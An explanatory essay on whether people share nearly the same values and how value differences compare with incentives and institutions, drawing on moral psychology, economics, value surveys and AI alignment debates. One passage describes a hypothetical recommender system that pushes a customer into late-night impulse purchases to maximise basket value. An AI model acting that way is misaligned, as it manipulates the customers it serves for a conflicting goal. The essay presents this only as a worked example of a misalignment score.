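# Whether people's values are nearly the same, and whether the differences matter less than institutions and incentives

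## What does the claim that people share nearly the same values say?

In moral psychology and social thought, the claim that people share nearly the same values usually means that ordinary people differ little in what they care about and in how much it troubles them to hurt others. On this view, most of the harm people do to each other comes from group pressure, incentives and institutions, and only a little from bad character. Psychologists, economists and historians have collected evidence about the claim. Artificial intelligence researchers also argue about it, because anyone who builds a very capable AI system has to decide whose wishes it should follow, and that decision matters less if people mostly want the same things.

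Suppose a clerk in a licensing office takes money from a builder and moves the builder's permit to the top of the pile. One explanation is that the clerk is greedy or doesn't mind cheating the people further down. Another is that the office encourages bribery, because the salary doesn't cover the rent, nobody audits the permits, the worst penalty is a reprimand, and the other four clerks take money too and would resent a colleague who made them look bad. Someone who favours the second explanation would expect an honest replacement to be taking money within a year.

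A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake and that guides their choices across situations. The clerk may value his family's comfort in this sense, but he wants the banknotes for what they buy. *Conscience* is the discomfort a person feels in harming, cheating or deceiving others, even when nobody finds out. An *incentive* is an outside reward or penalty attached to an act, such as the builder's money or the reprimand. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and enforcement that determines which incentives people face, such as an audit department. *Group dynamics* are the effects of authority, conformity and shared responsibility on what people do together, as with the other four clerks. The two explanations can both be true of one clerk, and comparing how much each explains is a problem of measurement.

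*AI alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want or ought to want from it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad split it into the technical problem of getting a system to act on a given set of values and the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. If people's values were nearly the same, much of the normative problem would go away.

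### Three different claims

People who say that humans share nearly the same values may mean any of these:

1. Human values lie close together compared with the values that all possible minds could have.
2. Differences in values explain little of how people behave.
3. Differences in values have negligible consequences, so it hardly matters whose values prevail.

The claim is easiest to defend when people are compared with all possible minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. That allows a very large range of possible minds, and humans make up little of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew this range as a map in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), with all of humanity in one "tiny little dot". He wrote that two AI designs might be less similar to each other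 than a person is to a petunia.

But closeness on that scale doesn't settle how much of people's conduct their values explain. A difference too small to notice on that scale can still matter to a customer who needs an honest clerk. Suppose ten clerks in the licensing office have the same pay, penalties and colleagues, and three of them take bribes. Those shared conditions can't explain why it is those three. Although all ten clerks are inside Yudkowsky's dot, the explanation must be something that differs between them, such as conscience, debts at home or a taste for risk.

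Nor do negligible consequences follow if values explain little of behaviour. Suppose that closing the audit department raises the share of clerks who take bribes from 5 percent to 80 percent, while at any given level of auditing the more scrupulous half of the clerks differ from the rest by a few points. Values then explain very little of what the clerks do. Somebody still has to decide whether to close the audit department. If that decision turns on how much one director minds cheating, a difference that hardly shows up across a thousand clerks ends up fixing the conduct of nearly all of them. (Whether human values would stay close together in the hands of people with far more power than a director is a harder question.)

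Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the people who put most weight on the dot, and they see no tension in this. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that individual humans "differ a lot in their values". They guess that more knowledge would settle some of those disagreements, as it did once legislators learned that leaded petrol damages children's brains, but they don't expect full agreement even from people who knew everything. They do expect a large majority to prefer that life on Earth not end, but people who agree on that can still disagree about nearly everything a parliament votes on.

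### The argument from shared biology

The best-known argument that people share nearly the same values comes from genetics. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) bases it on complex adaptations, which are biological machinery, such as wings or eyes, that needs many genes working together.

Such machinery has to evolve one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only in a body that already has gene A, then B brings little advantage while A is rare. So A must spread through almost the whole population before selection does much to favour B, and both must be nearly universal before selection does much to favour any later gene that depends on them.

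Sexual reproduction makes the requirement stricter, because it reshuffles the genes of two parents in every child. Yudkowsky's example is an adaptation that needs six genes, each independently present in a tenth of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The complete adaptation is then so rare that its genes hardly benefit from it, and they don't spread. If each gene were present in 99 percent of people, about 94 percent would have all six. Complex adaptations therefore have to be nearly universal, except in people in whom a mutation has broken them. The brain is made of such adaptations, so people share a brain design, and Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein's was very nearly the same as a village idiot's.

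The one exception he allows is that men and women can differ in emotional makeup where selection has pushed them in opposite directions, since neither sex can drive the other extinct. As evidence for the general claim, he cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known culture, which includes storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. He adds that people everywhere show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions.

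Tooby and Cosmides had already made a scholarly version of the 2008 argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They compared an organism to a car engine, which stops if almost any one part is redesigned without matching changes to other parts at the same time, but can still run if a part works a bit better or worse. Human stomachs similarly differ in size and shape, but all are recognisably stomachs. They expected minds to follow the same pattern, with inherited psychological differences being mostly differences of degree within machinery that everyone has.

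Some readers disputed the genetics in Yudkowsky's post. One pointed out that gene B can spread even if only 20 percent of the population carries gene A, provided B does no harm in the other 80 percent, though selection for B is then five times weaker. Others brought up traits that are advantageous only while rare, so that two variants persist side by side, and a cuttlefish species in which some males mimic females. Defenders answered that single-gene variants are not complex machinery, and that an animal can carry the genes for two designs and switch one off.

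A simpler objection weakens the inference from brains to values even more, without disputing the genetics. Another commenter used pity as the example. Even if the capacity for pity is a complex adaptation that everyone therefore has, it doesn't follow that everyone has the same amount, and in some people, such as psychopaths, it seems hardly to work at all. Tooby and Cosmides had already conceded the general point in their example of stomachs. Even writers who argue for larger biological differences between people accept that complex adaptations are shared. Sotala (2010), in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, summarised a disputed book whose authors agree that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but hold that minor genetic changes can spread fast and have strong effects.

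Tooby and Cosmides also distinguished a person's innate psychology, the inherited mechanisms, from the manifest psychology that those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. People with identical mechanisms but different childhoods become different adults. Values in the ordinary sense, the things that guide an adult's choices, are part of manifest psychology. So the genetic argument, if it works, shows that people have the same inherited mechanisms, but their values could still differ enough to cause conflict.

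The claim that human minds are close together among possible minds doesn't depend on this argument. In the 2012 thread *SEQ RERUN: The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, a reader who judged Yudkowsky's post "more wrong than right" added that human minds would fill only a very small part of the space of minds even if the strongest claims about differences of sex, ancestry and culture were all correct. That seems right, but it also shows how weak the claim is, since it would still be true if people differed enormously by any standard they use among themselves.

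### Weak differences, or no alignment at all

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has argued against the belief that political opponents have fundamentally different values and so must treat each other as enemies.

Alexander starts by distinguishing disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Two people may both want to help poor countries, but one thinks foreign aid works and the other thinks it props up corrupt governments. Better evidence would end their disagreement. Alexander suspects that many apparent clashes of values are really disagreements about facts, and he applies this idea to the hijackers of September 11, 2001. Someone with fairly ordinary values might have done what they did if he believed that their creed was literally true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would set off a general uprising. Alexander doesn't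 claim to know that the hijackers had ordinary values, only that the attack by itself doesn't settle whether they did.

Some people do say they hold different values. One says a country should look after its own citizens, another that foreigners count equally. Alexander replies that almost nobody lives by such principles. Those who say foreigners count equally don't campaign to move the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics in Africa, where a dollar goes further. Those who put their own country first still give money after a tsunami in Japan. He imagines two people with the same impulses, who both care more about their wives than about strangers and both give a little to Africa. One says that all people matter equally and treats his feeling for his wife as the exception. The other says that those closest to us come first and treats his donation as the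 exception.

Alexander finds that people's values fall along a bell curve, with a few very consistent people in each tail and most people muddled in the middle. No point on the curve marks where another person's values become fundamentally different from one's own. People also move along the curve. American liberals and conservatives shifted a good deal on immigration within about a decade. Alexander thinks they did so because it had become politically convenient, and that they drew on welcoming and unwelcoming instincts they already had.

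He admits some odd exceptions. He and a former girlfriend agreed on practically every political and social question, yet after perhaps a dozen debates they were no closer to agreeing on whether it is good to create additional happy people. He also differs from some fellow environmentalists in placing no value on biodiversity for its own sake. He is sure that he and his former girlfriend have a fundamental difference in values, but unsure whether he has one with the hijackers. His main point is that such differences don't line up with political tribes.

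Alexander argues from well-chosen examples and measures nothing, and his argument supports less than it may seem to. A continuous difference can still be large, as differences in height are. The swing on immigration shows that opinions on policy are malleable, but if people valued standing with their own side all along, their values didn't change. Alexander grants that the foreign aid budget has to be some particular number and that people who disagree about it will have to fight over it. His essay is informal evidence that values explain less of political conflict than partisans think, but he doesn't say that the differences have no consequences.

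Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), he wrote that humans are not aligned with each other "at any level of social organization above the individual". He asks the reader to imagine a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all five all the time. His other main example is an AI that advises a platoon in battle. The lieutenant, the sergeants and the soldiers all want to win and survive, but they have different careers, families and appetites for risk, and civilians and enemy soldiers are also on the field.

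Taken literally, "at any level" is too strong, and Miller's own text doesn't support it. He describes the interests inside such groups as partly overlapping. In the discussion that followed, he accepted that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, assault as worse than theft, and theft as worse than voluntary trade. When a reader objected that the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone, Miller agreed in principle but doubted that this would help in practice, because people cannot even agree to fund longevity research. His working claim, then, is that alignment between people is partial everywhere, which is much easier to believe.

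It is also about something different from Alexander's claim. The teenager and the grandparent in Miller's household might have exactly the same values and still make competing demands on the robot, since each wants its attention. The whole example is consistent with Alexander's claim.

### Same motive, incompatible wishes

People can share a value and still conflict if it is a *self-regarding value*, one that refers to its holder. For example, two clerks may both want to become head of the office. Described from outside, they have the same value, a wish for status, and a psychologist would give them the same score on it. But each wants to hold the post personally, and there is only one post.

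The useful measure here is *interpersonal misalignment*, the extent to which one person, acting on their own values, would bring about what another disvalues. This is different from how dissimilar their values are. Suppose two people divide 100 coins, and each values a coin in their own pocket at 1 and a coin in the other's pocket at *w*, which is between 0 and 1. Their values have the same form and the same weights. If *w* is 0, they are pure egoists, so whoever controls the division takes everything and the other gets 0 out of a possible 100. If *w* is 0.9, the one in control still takes everything, because 1 is more than 0.9, but the other values that outcome at 90, only 10 short of the best they could have had. In general the shortfall is 100 × (1 − *w*). The two people are equally similar whatever *w* is, but their misalignment ranges from total to none depending on how much each cares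 about the other.

People with different values also need not conflict. A clerk who cares most about his stamp collection has no reason to quarrel with one who cares most about her bees. Self-regarding values conflict only over things that are scarce or that rank people against each other. Two people who each want to be healthy can both benefit from the same vaccine, and if two clerks want the same post, opening a second office with its own post would end their rivalry. So how much self-regarding people clash depends partly on what their institutions make scarce.

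Miller argues that as long as living things reproduce and compete for finite resources, selection will keep some self-interest in them, and with it some conflict. A commenter in a discussion titled *are humans misaligned with evolution* made a similar point about AI, that agents which each sought power for themselves would necessarily be misaligned with one another. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post pointed out the problem this creates for building an AI on the wishes that all humans share. If much of what people want is to promote their own ends, their wishes overlap less than the similarity of their brains suggests.

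### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

In most of their papers, alignment researchers don't make clear which of these ideas they have in mind. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that focused on value alignment. Pairs of annotators answered thirteen questions about each paper and found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values.

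In 82 percent, preferences served as a proxy for values, usually in the form of a record of which of two chatbot answers a rater chose. This matters when judging how alike people are, because a choice reflects both a person's values and the incentives they face. The clerk who takes the builder's money has shown that he prefers taking it at that salary and with no audits. An observer who concluded that he values bribes would be mistaking an effect of the office's incentives for one of his values.

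The exact percentages may be off, because the sample favours much-cited papers and stops in 2024, and the annotators often disagreed. On whether a paper defines value, they gave the same answer 75 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 percent, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70 percent. Even if the percentages were off by ten points, most of the papers would still not define value.

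They also report that 91 percent of the papers named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did address the question in a 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. They conceded that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's hired labellers and its own researchers.

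## How can a difference in values be compared with the effect of an incentive?

The claim that values matter less than incentives compares two things measured in different units. Fines are measured in money and prison sentences in months, while values, if they are measured at all, are scored on questionnaires. We can't tell whether a two-point difference on a seven-point honesty scale matters more than a 500-euro fine until both are expressed in the same unit.

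One way to compare them is to ask how much a person would have to gain before doing a particular harmful act. This amount, the person's *moral cost*, expresses their conscience in money. The *net gain* is what the act brings in, less the outside penalties the person expects. If the builder offers the clerk 120 euros and there is a one in ten chance of a 200-euro fine, the net gain is 120 − 20 = 100 euros, at least for a clerk who doesn't mind risk. He takes the money if his moral cost is below 100 euros.

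Suppose that moral costs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, so that about two thirds of people have moral costs between 70 and 130. These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe a real population. People act when their net gain, *g*, exceeds their moral cost, so the share who act is Φ((*g* − 100)/30), where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. At a net gain of 40, only 2.3 percent act. At 100, half do, and at 160, 97.7 percent do.

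In this model, raising the clerks' average moral cost has the same effect as raising the expected penalty by the same amount. An office whose clerks have an average moral cost of 115 behaves like the original office with an extra expected penalty of 15. The effect of either change depends on the initial net gain from a bribe. At a net gain of 100, either change cuts the share of clerks who take bribes from 50 percent to 31 percent. At 160 it has little effect, and 93 percent still take them. At 40 the share falls from 2.3 percent to 0.6 percent, a drop of less than two percentage points that eliminates nearly three quarters of the bribes.

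So the claim that values matter less than incentives can mean, specifically, that people's moral costs vary little compared with how much the net gains they face vary, or could be made to vary.

The model leaves a lot out. It treats a euro as worth the same to everybody, although a clerk who badly wants money for his family is also acting on his values. It gives each person a single moral cost for the act, although a clerk whose four colleagues take bribes may feel less guilty about doing the same, as well as safer. It also implies that about 4 people in 10,000 have a negative moral cost and would do the harm for nothing. Still, personality psychologists have proposed a similar model. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* describes their Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation model, in which the effect of a trait depends on how far the situation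 allows the behaviour associated with it.

### Why the share of variance depends on the situations

Researchers often compare causes by the share of the variance in behaviour that each one accounts for. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. We can calculate it here by scoring each person 1 if they do the harmful act and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the net gain from acting is 40 in half the cases and 160 in the other half. Overall, half the people act, so the variance in behaviour is 0.25. In each kind of case, the share who act differs from the overall share by 0.477, so the variance between the two kinds is 0.477², or about 0.228. The situation therefore accounts for about 91 percent of the variance in behaviour (0.228 / 0.25), which looks like strong evidence that values hardly matter.

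With the same people and net gains of 85 and 115, the situation accounts for only about 15 percent. If the net gain is always 100, the situation accounts for none because it never varies. The table gives the full breakdown, assuming that every person faces each net gain once.

| Net gains, equally common | Share who act | Due to situation | Due to person | Due to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
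| 40 and 160 | 2.3% and 97.7% | 91.1% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 85 and 115 | 31% and 69% | 14.7% | 61.7% | 23.6% |
| 100 throughout | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column, which statisticians call the *interaction*, arises because a bigger bribe sways some people but not others. Every row has the same people with the same consciences, so the situation's share falls from 91 percent to zero only because the range of temptations changes.

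If net gains are 85 and 115 but moral costs have a standard deviation of only 7.5, the situation again accounts for 91 percent. A researcher who found that figure couldn't tell from it whether people's consciences were very similar, or whether their consciences were quite different and they faced very different temptations.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this criticism of variance analysis in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He was answering people who took a trait's heritability, the share of its variance due to genetic differences, as a guide to how much a change of environment could alter it. Lewontin pointed out that a simple change in the environment can completely alter a trait even if its heritability is 1. Otherwise, no inherited disorder of metabolism could be treated. Similarly, in the bottom row of the table, personal differences account for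 all of the variance, yet an extra penalty of 60 would cut the share who act from 50 percent to 2.3 percent.

Lewontin explained this by saying that variance analysis is "local", meaning that it describes the mixture of genes and environments in one population at one time. A different mixture can give different shares even if every gene works as before. He also doubted that shares of variance separate the causes at all. If two men lay bricks, one can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick.

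He showed that removing a source of variance can increase the total variance. The same can happen with bribes. Suppose 90 percent of cases have a net gain of 40 and 10 percent have a net gain of 160. About 12 percent of people act, the variance is about 0.10, and differences between situations account for most of it. If every net gain is instead 100, the situations no longer differ, but the variance rises to 0.25 because half of people act and half don't, depending on their consciences.

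In another of Lewontin's examples, one genotype does better in the cold and the other in the heat, so neither is better overall. If the population lives mostly in the cold, variance analysis shows a strong effect of genotype and almost no interaction. Consciences could differ in the same way. One clerk might take cash but refuse to bend the rules for a friend, while another would do the reverse. In an office where cash is the only temptation, the first clerk would look less honest. The philosopher Northcott took up Lewontin's critique more than thirty years later and concluded that variance analysis is a poor way to measure the strength of a cause.

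It is more useful to ask how much difference a particular change would make. In the office at a net gain of 100, where half the clerks take bribes, hiring people whose average moral cost is 130 would cut that share to 16 percent. Raising the expected penalty by 60 would cut it to 2.3 percent. Which policy is better depends on how hard it is to find such people and how hard it is to catch bribe-takers, and a share of variance doesn't measure either.

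### The person-situation debate

Psychologists argued about a similar comparison for more than two decades. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that people behave too inconsistently for us to learn much about them from broad personality traits. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers repeatedly found between a trait score from a questionnaire and something measured in another way (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Richard Nisbett later raised the supposed upper limit to 0.40.

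Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so even a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84 percent unexplained. That 84 percent includes measurement error, unmeasured traits and luck as well as the effects of situations, so it doesn't show that situations are more important than personality, as some psychologists inferred.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer checked the inference in 1983 by calculating the effects of situations on the same scale. They went back to some of the most famous experiments in social psychology and converted the results into correlations. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from Funder's textbook, lists what they found, ignoring here whether each effect was positive or negative:

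- Being in a hurry had a correlation of 0.39 with whether people helped someone in distress.
- The number of bystanders had a correlation of 0.38 with whether people helped.
- In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the correlation with obedience was 0.42 for the isolation of the victim and 0.36 for the closeness of the authority figure.
- The size of an incentive had a correlation of 0.36 with how far people changed their attitudes.

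These correlations are about as large as the one that critics of personality research had dismissed as small. They are also about as large as the correlation of 0.38 (the square root of 0.147) that comes from moving the net gain between 85 and 115 in the model. That change in the situation shifts the share who act from 31 percent to 69 percent, which is a big change, yet differences between people account for four times as much variance.

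Those experiments became famous partly because their results were striking. Funder's chapter cites a 2003 review of the wider literature by Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota, which found an average correlation of 0.21 for social psychology experiments, with about two thirds of experiments between 0.06 and 0.36. In the model, net gains of 92 and 108 would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.21.

Even 0.21 may be too high. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, points to a 2015 project in which only about a quarter of the social psychology experiments were successfully replicated. Funder and Ozer (2019) warned in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a correlation of 0.40 or more in psychology is probably a gross overestimate and will rarely appear in a large sample or a replication. Their 1983 comparison shows that the well-known effects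 of situations were no larger than those of traits, but both could be inflated. And since the experimenters chose how far apart to set their conditions, the average of 0.21 is as local as any of Lewontin's figures.

Defenders of personality research also pointed out that a single act is a poor test of a trait. Funder's chapter explains that a person's assertiveness may vary from day to day, but that these variations tend to cancel out over many occasions. In the model, suppose that the temptations people meet vary from day to day, with the same mean and standard deviation as their moral costs, and that scrupulous people meet the same temptations as everyone else. The correlation between a person's moral cost and whether they refrain on one particular day is then about 0.56, while the correlation between moral cost and how often they refrain over many days is about 0.98. A clerk's conscience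 is therefore a much better guide to how often the clerk will refuse bribes over a career than to whether the clerk will refuse one this afternoon, which also depends heavily on the bribe offered.

People can also have stable differences even when situations strongly affect their behavior. In an example from Funder's chapter, almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue.

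Funder regards the debate as over and thinks it was a mistake to set persons against situations. In Kurt Lewin's formula, *B = f(P, S)*, behaviour depends on both the person and the situation, and Funder calls it a misuse of the formula to run a variance analysis to find out which is more powerful. He also questions the common belief that people always underestimate the power of situations. If they did, he argues, parents, teachers and governments would keep being surprised by how easily they could change other people's behaviour. He thinks a massive effort more often has a disappointingly weak effect. His argument is informal, and many people can presumably remember being surprised by strong effects as well as weak ones.

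*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, a more recent tutorial on statistical methods, likewise reports a broad consensus that explaining behaviour requires both persons and situations. Mischel himself moved towards describing people by "if … then" patterns, such as being unsociable at work but sociable at home. In one study that Funder discusses, people's general dispositions had a stability of around 0.80, compared with about 0.30 for their individual patterns across situations. This gives some support for assigning each person one moral cost as a rough first approximation, although the study wasn't about conscience.

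### Treating everyone's tastes as the same

Economists explain behaviour by incentives partly because it is easy to attribute a difference in behaviour to different tastes, and an economist who does so usually stops looking for other causes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"), proposed treating tastes as things that "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". An economist who follows this approach keeps looking for a difference in prices or incomes to explain a difference in behaviour.

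To make this work, they used a broad idea of price. In their theory, a household combines market goods with its own time and skills to produce the things it ultimately wants, such as music appreciation. These things have no market price, but each has a *shadow price*, the value of the goods and time the household needs to produce a bit more of it.

Music was one of Stigler and Becker's main examples. They argued that people who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it because listening builds skill. A practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour than a beginner does, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it. The listener's taste for music appreciation, relative to other things, stays the same, although it looks as if it has changed.

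They explained heroin use in the opposite way. Using heroin makes later euphoria more expensive to produce, so the user gets less euphoria over time. If the user's demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as its price rises, the user will take more heroin to get it, again without any change in taste.

The method has advantages. An economist who decided early that the clerk was simply greedy might never find out that his salary doesn't cover the rent. Stigler and Becker said their assumption couldn't be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by whether it led to useful explanations. They also listed some things it couldn't yet explain, including why blood banks weren't responsible for the quality of their blood.

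For the same reason, the method can't show that people's tastes are alike. Suppose two clerks face a net gain of 100 from a bribe, and their moral costs are 70 and 130. The first takes the bribe and the second refuses. But we could also describe them as having the same moral cost, 100, and net gains of 130 and 70. Perhaps the second clerk's strict upbringing raised the shadow price of a dishonest income. The second description fits every choice that either clerk makes, because behaviour in the model depends only on the difference between the net gain and the moral cost, and that difference hasn't changed for either clerk.

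The differences are then counted as differences in prices rather than tastes, but they haven't gone away. The builder's rivals still do better with the second clerk, and the two clerks still behave differently under the same rules. An economist who applied Stigler and Becker's method successfully for a whole career would have shown that prices and incomes, broadly defined, can explain a lot. But the economist couldn't conclude from this that people share the same values, because the method assumes that they do.

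The reverse mistake, which is just as easy to make, is to explain every act by a special taste for that act. Economists object that such explanations "explain everything and therefore nothing". Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, replied that the objection holds only if there is no independent evidence about people's preferences, and he thought personality psychology could supply it. If a questionnaire from last year predicts which of two clerks will take the bribe this year, then explaining the difference by conscience is not empty, because the prediction could have turned out wrong.

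Another way to get evidence is to compare different people under the same rules. Economists could do this when diplomats from many countries parked in New York without having to pay their fines. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum (2014)*, an experiment with nearly the same title as Stigler and Becker's article, used their framework and randomly changed participants' opportunities. It found that individuals differed considerably at a single point in time on its indicators of preferences, which were risk, competitiveness and confidence. None of these measures conscience, but the result is evidence against the claim that people literally have identical preferences, a stronger claim than Stigler and Becker needed for their method.

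### Scoring conflict between goals

The moral-cost model compares people by what it takes to get them to do one harmful act, but it doesn't measure how misaligned they are with each other. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for something close to that, adapted from an earlier model of controversy in human populations. The score applies to any group of people, AI systems or both.

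The score depends on who is in the group and on the *problem area*, such as buying groceries. Each member of the group has at most one goal in each area and gives it a weight *w* between 0 (doesn't care) and 1 (cares as much as possible). Each pair of goals has a conflict value *c*, from 0 for goals that are fully compatible to 1 for goals that exclude each other. The misalignment between two members is

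*c* × √(*w*₁ × *w*₂).

The score for an area is the average misalignment over all pairs of people, and the overall score is the average over all areas. If one member of a pair doesn't care about an area at all, the pair's misalignment there is zero, however incompatible their goals are. Two people can be badly misaligned in one area and have no conflict in another.

One of the case studies has three members: a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender system, which suggests products in an app. The customer's goal is convenience at a low price (weight 0.8), the retailer's is profit (0.9), and the recommender system's is maximum basket value at checkout (1.0). When the customer buys groceries, the purchase largely serves all three goals. Kierans and colleagues set the conflict between every pair at 0.1, which gives values of about 0.085, 0.089 and 0.095 for the three pairs,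 and an average of 0.09.

With household goods, the recommender system gets the customer to buy, late at night, clearance holiday items that the customer doesn't need and later returns. The customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6), the retailer wants to move its inventory (0.7), and the recommender system still maximises the value at checkout (1.0). The conflict is 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and recommender system, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender system. The pairs score about 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25, which average 0.42. Averaging the two areas gives an overall score of 0.26.

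Kierans and colleagues note that these scores match their intuition that the three are much better aligned over groceries. This is a weak test, since they also chose the weights and conflict values. The case is more useful for showing how to do the calculation than as evidence about shopping.

The score can be misleading when applied to self-regarding values. By definition, two members with the same goal have a conflict of 0. If a researcher writes "become head of the office" for both clerks who want the same post, the score shows no misalignment between them. To get the right answer, the researcher has to write "Anna becomes head" and "Ben becomes head" and set the conflict to 1. Two researchers could therefore give the same office very different scores by wording the goals differently.

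The goals in the case study also mix values with incentives. Suppose the retailer rewarded the recommender system only for purchases that customers kept, and this lowered the system's conflict with the customer from 0.9 to 0.2. The score for household goods would fall from 0.42 to 0.24, although the customer's values hadn't changed. A high score therefore doesn't show that people have very different values, any more than a high share of variance for situations shows that they have similar ones.

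The score also doesn't account for power, because every member of the group is equally likely to be drawn for a pair. The recommender system decides what the customer sees, but both have the same weight in the score. In a score for the licensing office, the director who can close the audit department would count the same as each clerk.

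## How much do the values people state differ?

The last section used invented moral costs and goal weights. To get real figures, researchers usually ask people what matters to them, many with questionnaires designed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he describes ten basic values that people in all cultures recognise, including benevolence, security and power.

The shorter questionnaire consists of 21 brief portraits of imaginary people. One of the two portraits for benevolence describes a person who finds it very important to help those around them and look after their well-being. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A respondent's score for a value is their average rating of the two or three portraits for that value.

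GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends *centring* these scores, which means subtracting a respondent's average over all the portraits from their score for each value. If Anna scores 6 on benevolence and averages 5 overall, while Ben scores 4 and averages 3, both have a centred score of 1. This makes sense if Anna just tends to pick higher numbers, but it hides a real difference if she cares more than Ben about everything. Centred scores are a guide to which values a person puts first, but not to how much the person would give up for them, which could differ greatly between two clerks with the same score for benevolence.

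The European Social Survey (2023) describes the ten values as probably covering the major orientations that people recognise across cultures. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports a check on this, in which researchers in 18 countries each added as many as six values that seemed important locally. Each addition turned out to go with one of the ten.

### The ranking that most nations share

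Schwartz and Bardi used a longer questionnaire, in which people rate 56 or 57 values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Their data came from roughly representative samples of adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. The table shows the average order of importance in each group.

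| Value | What the person cares about | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for themselves | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
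| Achievement | Success by their society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | The customs of their culture or religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Individual nations mostly stay close to this order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten average ratings with the averages of all the other nations in the same set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

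The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where the mean correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. All the black African samples rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. A few of these samples had unreliable data, but the African samples correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, which suggests that the respondents shared a different ranking rather than answering at random.

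The adult samples were also less representative than "13 nations" suggests. The South African adults were employed white people in one town, the Chinese adults were 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the Russian adults were 189 people in Moscow. Poor and rural people are probably underrepresented in all three sets, and the African results are a reason to think this matters.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that so many nations rank values similarly because groups need their members to cooperate, to work and to have some of their own desires satisfied, in that order. In their account, parents and teachers therefore put the most effort into instilling the benevolence values of helpfulness, honesty and loyalty. They offer this as a plausible theory, without definitive evidence. If they are right, the ranking partly reflects what people everywhere learn to praise.

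People who have learned to praise honesty may also overstate how much they care about it. Against this, Schwartz and Bardi cite data from Finland and Israel in which people who tend to present themselves favourably didn't rate values as more important than others did. But if everybody overstates their honesty by the same amount, comparing one respondent with another won't reveal it. They also list many kinds of behaviour that the ratings predict, from voting to environmental behaviour, so the answers aren't empty, although giving them costs nothing. (What people do when money is at stake is the subject of the next section.)

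### How far groups overlap

A ranking of national averages leaves out how much individuals differ. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, instead measured how much the full range of answers overlapped between groups defined by such things as gender, age, education and country. Across 22 variables, including values, moral attitudes and trust, two groups' answers overlapped by more than 90 percent on average.

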